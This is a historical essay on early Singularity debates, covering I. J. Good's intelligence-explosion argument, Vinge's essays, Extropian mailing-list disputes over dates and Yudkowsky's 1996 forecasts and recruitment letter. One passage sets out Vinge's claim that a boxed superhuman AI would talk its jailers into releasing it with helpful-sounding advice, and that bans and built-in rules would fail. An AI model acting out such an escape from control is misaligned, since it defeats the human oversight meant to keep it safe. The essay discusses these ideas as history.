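# The Singularity as a motive for action or a forecast: the early Singularitarian debates

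## The idea of the Singularity and the people who argued about it

Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than any human's and the break in history they expect to follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name in the early 1980s. During the 1990s, a few futurists took up the idea and argued over what anyone should do about it. Most of them subscribed to an email list belonging to a group called the Extropians.

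If machines will outthink people within a few decades, people could try to predict when, prepare for it, bring it about sooner, influence which machine comes first and what goals it has, or stop anyone from building one. Subscribers who had read the same few books disagreed about which of these responses made sense. They disagreed partly about facts, such as how hard intelligence would be to program. But they also used "Singularity" for at least three different claims, and a response that makes sense for one may not make sense for another.

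### Good's argument

The core idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965) made the argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

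Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine nearly implies that it could design better machines, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Repeated improvement becomes a runaway only if the designer gets better at least as fast as the next improvement gets harder, and Good offered no argument about whether this would happen. He did argue for an earlier step, from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

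Good had given an earlier, more concrete version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). The first step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The next, at many times the expense, was to build one with that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. People would then educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The idea is older still. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) found that Good had described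 the explosion in 1959 and that in 1951 Turing already expected machines "to take control".

Good's 1965 paper opens with a call for speed: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." A few pages later, Good took a published estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he conceded that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. The short paper therefore contains a forecast (more probable than not within the twentieth century), a call for haste, a condition about control and an admission that the outcome could be bad. Later writers tended to take up only one or two of these.

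### Vinge's two statements

Vinge taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as "impenetrable" as the middle of a black hole. Writing partly as a novelist, he complained that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

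Vinge (1993) gave the fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He explained the speed he expected by comparing natural selection, which tests solutions in the world, with people, who run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be about as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

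Vinge quoted Good's argument but thought it did not go far enough, because a machine of the kind Good described would no more be anybody's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, people cannot prevent it. Advances in automation confer such an advantage in trade, war and even art that forbidding them by law "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Locking the machine up would fail too, because one that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to its release. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker, and competition would favour more dangerous machines. The argument against bans is the least complete of these, because Vinge showed that whoever abstains alone will lose out but gave little support for his claim that it is impossible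 for everyone to abstain together.

"And yet ... we are the initiators," Vinge wrote. He argued that even the largest avalanche starts from something small, and that people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is the right one. He suggested putting more work into what he called intelligence amplification, meaning tools that make people and machines cleverer together. His examples included chess tournaments open to joint human and computer teams, and network software that would let a group work as one organism. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer, but admitted that it was not. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

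He also described a future without the Singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex work of designing it, and the world would settle into a golden age that was also an end of progress. Readers could quote this essay whether they wanted to treat the Singularity as fate or do something about it.

### Three meanings of one word

The oldest meaning of "Singularity" is accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge credited von Neumann with the word but thought he had meant very fast ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence". The older meaning remained in use. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues), Dani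 Eder and Peter McCluskey described a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture supports more people, so more brains are at work and the next technology arrives sooner. Physical limits must eventually slow the process, so the Singularity is the period when progress is fastest, and it doesn't require a superhuman mind. On this view, the natural response is to forecast the change and prepare to adapt, because no particular person causes it and hardly anyone can hurry or stop it.

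Vinge's black hole stands for a limit on what people can foresee, an event horizon of prediction. According to Elon University's record of his 1995 interview in *Wired*, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1993 he had suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, might still never reach a human insight. People could be as limited compared with a mind that differed from theirs in kind and not only in speed.

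If the event horizon means that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond the Singularity, it undermines nearly every practical response. Nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of getting there to another, so trying to steer would be pointless, as would most preparation. Nor could anyone bring the horizon closer by working at it. Eder and McCluskey noticed that on this definition the Singularity should recede as the years pass, since "the horizon moves with us". A looser reading, that forecasting will become much harder, leaves room to plan but hardly describes a singularity.

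The intelligence explosion is the runaway process Good described. Unlike the curve and the horizon, it has a definite starting point, when somebody builds a machine. People can fund that work, hurry it, make it safe or forbid it. A passage in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, urges people "to control, or at least contain" any artificial intelligence capable of improving itself. That demand would make no sense if applied to a curve or a horizon. Bostrom observed in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that "singularity" by then often meant this narrower prediction about self-improving machines, and that transhumanists still disagreed about whether to believe it.

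Vinge held all three ideas. He cited accelerating progress as evidence, proposed an intelligence explosion as the mechanism, and concluded that we could not predict what would come after it. Someone who agreed with him about one idea could easily assume that the other two followed, and many exchanges on the Extropian list went wrong because of this assumption.

### The Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their present limits. Bostrom traced the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, writing in 1957. The Extropians were the most energetic branch of transhumanism in the 1990s. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) dated their movement from the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, in August or September 1988. Max More and a friend who used the name T. O. Morrow edited the issue and published fifty copies. A mailing list followed in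 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved onto the web in 1997.

The word "extropy" suggests the opposite of entropy, and More defined it as a measure of such things as intelligence, energy, vitality, opportunity and growth. The group was enthusiastic about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), smart drugs, molecular manufacturing and copying minds into computers. Most members were libertarians, many of them radical, and official doctrine ruled out socialist Extropians. Hibbert and colleagues listed the five principles as Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order, with the mnemonic "Best do it so!" Extropians were supposed to expect a wonderful future and work to bring it about. One answer in the FAQ, which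 Robert Munafo wrote from an outline of More's, treats "the importance of proactive effort" as a core belief of transhumanists generally.

The Singularity fitted awkwardly into this. If a superhuman mind will arrive in thirty years and solve everything, a career in ageing research looks like a poor use of time. People were joking about this early on. In spring 1994, a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* described the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers talk about "how pointless it is to work in 'doomed' industries" such as microelectronics and genetic engineering. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom the AI researcher Goertzel calls an Extropian hero, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that "it doesn't matter what people do", since machines would leave them behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel, who had friends in the movement and disliked its politics, thought this detachment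 clashed with More's talk of benevolence. It is just as hard to reconcile with proactive effort.

Several people did much of the arguing. Max More, the founder, had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford before taking a doctorate in philosophy in California. He expected a surge of progress without a sudden break. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, tried to get people to say which Singularity they meant. Robin Hanson, an economist, kept asking how cleverer machines would make growth explode. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, thought that people might predict a little about superhuman minds, much as insects get by among humans. Damien Sullivan, who posted from a Caltech address, suggested that companies and markets already did much of what others expected from the Singularity. Eugene Leitl, who posted from Munich, wrote a great deal.

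The seventh was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was a teenager for most of this period and whose email signature in 1999 included "Heading for Singularity". He cared less about life extension and molecular manufacturing than about building a machine smarter than people, which could then work out the rest. He proposed to do this with "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code and so make itself steadily smarter. He later adopted the word "Singularitarian" for himself and helped to found an institute.

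### What survives of the arguments

The early evidence for these debates is incomplete. Harvey Newstrom, a member of the list, told Yudkowsky that it used to admit only paying members, that the rules forbade them to copy postings to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky, who had thought the list began in 1996, was appalled. In his reply of June 1999, headed *Re: Nextropians*, he compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. Newstrom was speaking from memory, and individual subscribers may well have kept private copies. Still, the public record is fullest from 1996 onward, so the list's first reactions to Vinge's 1993 essay are mostly unavailable.

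The later record has a different bias, toward the people who posted most. A few daily posters can look like the whole movement, while subscribers who only read the list left almost no trace. This matters a good deal for the dispute over whether believing in the Singularity makes people stop working, because someone who read Vinge, believed him and dropped a project had no particular reason to write to the list about it.

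## The Singularity as a forecast: how dates were derived and tested

A forecast is a claim with a date, which lets people argue over it beforehand and check it afterwards. Much writing about the Singularity says only that it will come "soon", which sets no date by which the claim could be proved wrong. Good guessed 1978, which turned out to be wrong. In 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence "within thirty years". Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, so the window is less firm than it looks, but anyone will be able to check it after 2030.

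### Vinge's grounds

Vinge based the window largely on progress in computer hardware, which had followed what he called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. To derive a date from that curve, he needed to know how much further hardware had to improve, and estimates differed widely. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. One minority there estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

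If computers double in power every eighteen months, they become a thousand times more powerful in fifteen years and ten billion times more powerful in fifty. Counting from 1992, the two minorities therefore disagreed about whether hardware would catch up with the human brain around 2007 or around 2042. Moravec's range, 2002 to 2032, is very close to Vinge's window.

Vinge didn't explain how he chose the limits of his window, which resembles Moravec's range. Vinge's window should have been later, because he expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

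He said that if the pessimists about neurons were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, as in his picture of a future without the Singularity. Such a leveling off would count against his forecast, and readers could check for it long before 2030.

### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

The most explicit derivation of a date came three years later. Yudkowsky (1996) gave the argument in six lines of *Nanotechnology*, an email of 28 November to someone who had praised that technology in *Fortune* magazine. He argued that computers double in power every eighteen months, or more exactly every eighteen *subjective* months, as the researchers experience them. Computing power would therefore go to infinity three years after computers matched human researchers. He took the brain to need 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the time to manage 10^12, and concluded that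 the Singularity would occur in "approximately 2025".

The gap between 10^12 and 10^17 is a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months each, these take just under 25 years, from November 1996 to the autumn of 2021. Yudkowsky didn't write out the last step, but adding the three years of runaway growth gives late 2024, close to the date he announced.

Each factor of ten added to the figure for the brain delays the date by five years, and the people at the 1992 workshop had differed by seven factors of ten. Yudkowsky's own figures also changed. His email advertised a web page called *Staring into the Singularity*, and the version that Hanson quoted two years later has computers reaching human equivalence around 2035.

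The three years come from a geometric series. Suppose that one day computers take over from the people who design computers, and at first work exactly as fast. Their first doubling takes the usual eighteen months. They now run on hardware twice as fast, so they get through eighteen months of work in nine months on the calendar. The next doubling takes four and a half months, and so on:

18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 36 months.

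| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Months elapsed | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 | 2 times |
| 2 | 9 months | 27 | 4 times |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 31.5 | 8 times |
| 4 | 2.25 months | 33.75 | 16 times |
| 10 | about a day | just under 36 | 1,024 times |

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so the calculated speed becomes infinite on a definite day, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Vinge never claimed a singularity of this kind, and in 1998 he said the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something becomes infinite.

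The series is correct, so any mistake must lie in its premises. One premise is that a computer with the raw speed of a brain is already a competent researcher, without anyone having to solve a software problem first. Vinge had expected the opposite. Another is that only the researchers' thinking speed limits progress. If each doubling also needed three months of physical work to build and test a new production line, the time per doubling would fall towards three months but never below it. Computers would then become sixteen times faster every year, but their speed would never become infinite.

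The sum also assumes that later doublings are no harder than the first. If each doubling takes 50 percent more thought than the last, the calendar times shrink by a quarter at each step, and the total comes to six years rather than three. If each takes twice as much thought, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and computer speed keeps doubling every eighteen months as before. Good had left open whether designers improve faster than their task gets harder, and Yudkowsky's arithmetic gives a date because it assumes they do.

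He knew that the calculation was crude. In the same email that gave the date, he called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. This suggests that he trusted the conclusion for other reasons and used the calculation to get a stranger's attention.

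Some subscribers disliked the whole practice of predicting dates. In a December 1996 message titled *PREDICTION*, Gregory Sullivan warned against naive extrapolation and recommended an article of forecasts by a writer named Stine to anyone who liked to put dates on the Singularity. One of the article's illustrations showed a couple dining in a lunar colony, with a view of a swimming pool, a lake, a zoo and a golf area. Sullivan called it a "good move" that Stine had given no year for the colony.

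Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He extended the law to thought, and by 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Nearly ninety years later, Yudkowsky reached the same date from an unrelated curve. A steep curve can be extrapolated to give a date for almost any event, so the date is informative only if there is a good reason to connect the curve to the event.

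### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long. To get a better argument, he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. He invited Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, but none of the five was among the thirteen who contributed. The contributors were mostly transhumanists and science-fiction writers, so the discussion lacked several of the people best placed to say how hard a thinking machine would be to build.

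Vinge replied to the comments, and the argument moved to the Extropian list, where it ran from 6 to 19 September 1998. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, told subscribers that Vinge had warned he might be slow and brief because of his teaching.

In his written replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Both points were milder than his earlier claims, since he no longer gave dates and wrote "less understandable" instead of "completely unknowable".

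Hanson was satisfied about the unknowability but not about the timing, which he called the central issue. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would agree that if humanity's descendants survive for another billion years, they may well build superhuman minds and a world that people now can hardly picture. Vinge, however, expected the minds within decades and the strange world within a few years after that. He supported this timeline mainly with his old analogy between natural selection and minds that run simulations.

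Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he cited historical evidence against it. Growth had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had hardly changed over the last century even though computing speeds had soared. In his written comment, he added that cheaper or quicker thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, which gives the economy a jump in output but does not imply permanently faster growth.

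Hal Finney defended Vinge by proposing a threshold that computers might not have reached, because they still did too small a share of the world's thinking for their effect to show. If they kept improving, and could use problem-solving methods as good as people's, they would do most of the thinking within a few decades and then nearly all of it. Hanson answered that even under these assumptions the economy would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge described. Finney's reply meets the historical objection, since a century of slow growth is weak evidence about what happens past a threshold. But it makes the claim much harder to test in advance, because a believer in the threshold would expect no explosion until it was reached.

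Max More was sure that people would eventually build a machine of human ability, but he doubted that it would quickly make itself superhuman. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and they have not managed to raise it. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and to change the world it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. His objection to the three-year sum was therefore that every step includes work that faster thinking cannot shorten. He also noted that businesses had used computers for decades before any gain in productivity became apparent.

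Hanson then challenged the calculation itself. He called *Staring into the Singularity* the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but asked whose thinking determined how fast hardware improved. If it was all of humanity's, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, and it hadn't. If it was computer engineers', doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, and he didn't expect anyone to believe that. Damien Sullivan added that chip designers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips. This feedback loop had been running for years and had so far produced exponential but not explosive growth.

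Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He said the scenario, which he called "Recursive Moore's Law", was not plausible, because nobody could justify continuing an eighteen-month doubling for ever. He thought the real process would go faster, since the calculation left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He based his own forecast on confidence in his ability, writing, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Given a computer as powerful as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he believed he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later.

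The young programmer's confidence in a project that did not exist was much harder to dispute than the arithmetic, because nobody could check it, whereas Hanson could check a premise about doubling times against history. By then Yudkowsky also owned T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", and he explained that the year was a target date, not a prediction. Missing the target would not necessarily disprove anything he believed about the world.

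Vinge had a good answer to Alexander Chislenko's complaint about extrapolation. Chislenko, another of the commentators, recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He thought that people who had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space always picked the quantity that was about to peak. Vinge agreed, but said that computing power differed because it had a plausible connection to the creation of superhuman intelligence.

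He also described how the connection might fail. He imagined someone in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that nothing would happen. He suggested, as a possibility and not as a true principle, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then bring the same small gain, so exponential progress in chips would yield only steady progress in what they can do.

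Vinge proposed watching how people built large systems. If they kept using deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's law preventing the Singularity. If the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic, "biological" methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. On the list, he also ranked the outcomes by likelihood. The most likely was a very abrupt transition arising from a fine-grained network of small devices, followed by no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complexity. His 1993 essay had not suggested that he considered failure so likely.

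### Whether anyone can understand posthumans

A dated forecast is more useful if people can also say something about what follows the date. Finney took up the popular comparison that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to insects. He argued that insects have a working model of the parts of the world that matter to them, even though they understand nothing, so asking whether they understand humans is the wrong test. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and this model works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches benefit greatly from humans without predicting anything about human culture. People might likewise draw a few simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds while understanding almost nothing of what those minds think.

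This modest result may not comfort anyone, since the insects that do well are the ones people have failed to exterminate, but it is evidence against the claim that nobody can know anything. The physicist Michael Nielsen made a similar point with probabilities. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Prediction means judging some futures more likely than others, and Nielsen saw no reason why people should have to treat every future after the Singularity as equally likely. Hanson said more bluntly that Vinge's word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped a great many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried.

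Hanson, who organised the discussion, had wanted Vinge to defend his claims, and said he would settle for agreement that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. He didn't think Yudkowsky's analysis could substitute for Vinge's, because its assumptions were too unusual. Yudkowsky offered it anyway, saying that Vinge was busy. Yudkowsky had already conceded that debate requires a specific model with "challengeable assumptions" and that Vinge's account was too abstract to provide one. After Vinge restated his two points on 16 September, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He now took "singularity" to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and treated Vinge's striking opinions about dates and speed as separate from the concept. Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend those opinions. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the speed of the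 transition in 2008.

### Analysis as work

By an engineer's standards, two weeks of email had produced nothing. Nick Szabo, a programmer whom Hanson also invited, had answered the same complaint four years earlier about nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines atom by atom. People kept asking why its supporters talked about it but never built anything. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) replied that they misunderstood the work. Drexler and others were working out what can and cannot be built, much as theoretical computer scientists prove which problems are easy, hard or impossible and leave others to write the programs.

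Szabo required such work to start from mature, well-tested physics and use simple designs with generous margins for error. He excluded wormholes, because the physics is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, because they would need a new scientific discovery. Above all, the analyst shows that something *can* happen, without predicting that it *will*. Szabo wrote that hopes for an early molecular assembler (a machine that builds other things molecule by molecule) were "false optimism" that distracted from the real value of Drexler's results.

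Szabo gave two reasons why the work matters before anyone can build the machines. Governments base policy on fifty-year projections, which he thought "at best complete nonsense" if they ignored what engineers might be able to do by then. Individuals also make long-range choices, such as whether to be frozen after death, which depends on whether any possible technology could repair the damage. He wrote that Pascal's wager would look much better if he could read "the blueprints and spreadsheets for Heaven". He also wrote business plans for mining gold on Mars, to show which ventures might one day be profitable, and was amused when people wished him luck in finding investors.

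This is a good defence of analysis, but it covers less of the Singularity than Extropians might have liked. Nobody had a mature theory of intelligence in the 1990s, so forecasters had to assume a scientific advance to predict when a thinking machine would arrive. Szabo had ruled out long-range weather forecasting for that reason. Some narrower claims do pass his test. In Hanson's discussion, Nielsen listed things that even a superhuman machine could not do if current physics and mathematics are right. It could not signal faster than light, copy an unknown quantum state, or efficiently solve certain problems that mathematicians have proved intractable. These limits don't yield a date, but they tell us something about what lies beyond the supposed horizon, and Nielsen could identify them without building anything.

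### How the dates have fared

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, predicted dates for developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. A retrospective written decades later ranked Drexler's thirty-year forecasts last of the seven. He expected that by 2026 there would be working molecular assemblers, revived frozen patients and minds copied into computers. None of these exists. Drexler may have been right about what physics allows but was badly wrong about when people would do it, which fits Szabo's distinction between the two.

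The record of machine intelligence forecasts before 2012 gave little reason to trust any forecaster. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts and non-experts alike most often place AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The midpoint of Vinge's window, about 24 years ahead when he chose it, falls within that range. The paper also found that experts' forecasts look just like earlier ones that failed.

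Human history did not end by 2025, as Yudkowsky had forecast. His hardware forecast, however, did well. On his curve, computers should have reached 10^15 operations a second in late 2011, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, reported that they already had. The largest machines passed 10^17 in the late 2010s, a few years ahead of his curve. If that had been enough to match human researchers, the three-year runaway would have been over by the early 2020s. So he was wrong either about how much computing the brain does or about hardware being sufficient, and the failure of the date alone doesn't settle which. Someone who thinks the brain does a thousand times more computing than he assumed can repeat his calculation and get a date around 2040.

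The period Vinge forecast for the Singularity has not yet ended. In 2010 he kept the same schedule and called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. The first sign that he might be wrong would have been hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, which did not happen. His 1998 test of method looks even better. He had guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms, and from about 2012 the leading AI systems were neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step. Persistent technological unemployment, which he had named as a sign that the Singularity was approaching, had not clearly arrived by late 2026.

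By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. In 2010 Vinge had described creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no system had done that. The window he set had four more years to run.

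## Spreading the idea: the form letter of 1996

In the last days of November 1996, Yudkowsky tried to recruit people with his forecast. He sent it to a wealthy stranger, and two days later he asked the Extropian list to help him write a version for everybody else.

The stranger was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the day. Yudkowsky left out the name when he posted the letter, but he quoted remarks Andreessen had made in *Fortune*. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *MEDIA*, had copied the same remarks to the list on 23 November. Andreessen had told the magazine that there was "no reason death should happen" and that somebody would make a great deal of money from nanotechnology within thirty years. Sullivan noted that Andreessen was worth more than $100 million and could pay for research.

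Three days later Chris Hind, another subscriber, suggested introducing Andreessen to the Extropians. On the 28th Yudkowsky wrote to Andreessen directly, explaining that no Extropian had been in touch because "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". Two and a half hours after Yudkowsky posted the letter, Hind (1996), in *Recruit Marc Andreessen*, was still asking whether anyone knew how to reach Andreessen.

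Andreessen's favourite novels included Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, which is built around nanotechnology. Oddly for a sales letter, Yudkowsky followed his six-line derivation of 2025 by telling him that the novel's scenes were unlikely, because the era of merely human minds would end before nanotechnology became so familiar. He then admitted that his own arguments were implausible. Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document, Yudkowsky (1999) was still imagining what to do if Andreessen "walks up and hands us ten million dollars". Andreessen later became a billionaire venture capitalist, and *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (Hagy, 2023) reported on his manifesto praising technology and free markets.

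### Fifteen points

The larger campaign began with an "exhortation to action" from another subscriber, who wanted the list to start a "gigantic wildfire" by picking out the people best able to spread Extropian ideas. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Extropian Form Letter*, proposing a shared outline that would introduce the Singularity to people who had never heard of it. Any Extropian could turn the outline into an article, so it would appear in many places with many slants. He wanted to leave out the rest of Extropian culture, because a smaller idea is easier to grasp and remember.

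List members used the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from mind to mind, and they had been discussing for months how to spread Extropian memes. Yudkowsky's title for the outline was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." He chose the first two words to grab attention and the year "to emphasize immediate importance". He meant the last clause to distance the letter from environmental warnings, which he thought people were tired of, and from religious prophecies of the end.

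That evening Yudkowsky gave a reason for each of the fifteen points:

| Points | Content | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Computers double in power every two "subjective" years; minds that improve minds; the word "Singularity" | Easy arguments that catch attention; a snappy name helps an idea spread |
| 4–6 | Whether this is good; people who expect doom; people who hope to copy their minds into computers | A threat holds the reader, then the hopeful view calms the fear and makes a ban on nanotechnology less likely |
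| 7–10 | Nanotechnology, its nearness, its replacement of the economy, and "gray goo", the danger that it destroys the planet | Makes the upheaval vivid; near threats and goals get more attention |
| 11–13 | Raising intelligence, the runaway that follows, the end of human society | Essential to the idea, though the first two are hard to convey |
| 14 | The Singularity as an "Interim Meaning of Life" | Ties the new idea to beliefs the reader already holds |
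| 15 | History is about to end | The message that people should pass on |

Point 14 came from a web page that Yudkowsky had announced less than two weeks earlier. In *Sites*, he wrote that the interim meaning of life was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

Most of his reasons concern what a reader will notice, fear or remember. He treated the date the same way. When Finney said that 2025 might be effective for dramatic impact but was very uncertain, Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity could "quite possibly" come before the turn of the century, and that he had already said so on his web page. The title would therefore have given the public a single year, although Yudkowsky thought the Singularity might come 25 years earlier.

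Yudkowsky kept 2025 in the title, a year he had derived for Andreessen two days before, although his outline no longer supported it. The doubling time for computer power was eighteen months in the letter and two years in the outline. If the letter's other figures stay the same, this change moves the end of the runaway from about 2025 to about 2034.

Hind liked the idea of an earlier date because many people already expected something world-changing in 2000, and some of that excitement could carry over to the Singularity. Kennita Watson, another subscriber, feared that as the millennium approached, readers would confuse the letter with the placards of street-corner prophets. Both were discussing which associations would help or hurt the message, and those associations have no bearing on when anyone will build a superhuman mind.

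### Finney and Sullivan object

Finney doubted that anyone could attach dates to the outline. He wrote that people had been predicting breakthroughs in artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and there had been almost no progress. Copying minds into computers would require breakthroughs in many fields, and the research might go even more slowly if it risked causing pain to conscious subjects. Nanotechnology was difficult because it is very hard to build a molecular assembler without already having one. An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and Finney saw little advance since researchers had spelled out "IBM" with a few dozen. He still thought the outline gave a plausible big picture.

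Yudkowsky answered that he knew all this and that most of the list probably did too. He said the objections were sophisticated and presupposed an understanding that newcomers didn't have. He wanted comments on the choice and order of the points, "NOT NOT NOT the ideas themselves".

That is a fair reply to some of Finney's remarks, such as his aside about group minds in one of Vinge's novels, but a poor one to his point about the date. A newcomer can understand "nobody knows when" without any background, and needs to hear it more than an expert, who would discount the year anyway. Yudkowsky had also asked the list which objections the letter must counter, so Finney was answering his question.

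Damien Sullivan asked whether the letter was for the masses or for sophisticated technical people, then found the answer further down the message, where Yudkowsky wrote that the idea should "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". Sullivan asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to it. He also pointed out that the doubling argument, which Yudkowsky had put first because it was the easiest to understand, was the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky replied that this was "MEMETIC ENGINEERING", not philosophy.

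Sullivan said this missed the point, because the most useful people to recruit are also the most likely to think about an argument before accepting it. If they find the extrapolation silly, they will trust the rest of the letter less. A weak argument may win over many casual readers and still lose the few programmers and scientists the campaign needs. Sullivan added that he himself had a "bias toward truth and honesty", which he presented as a cognitive flaw.

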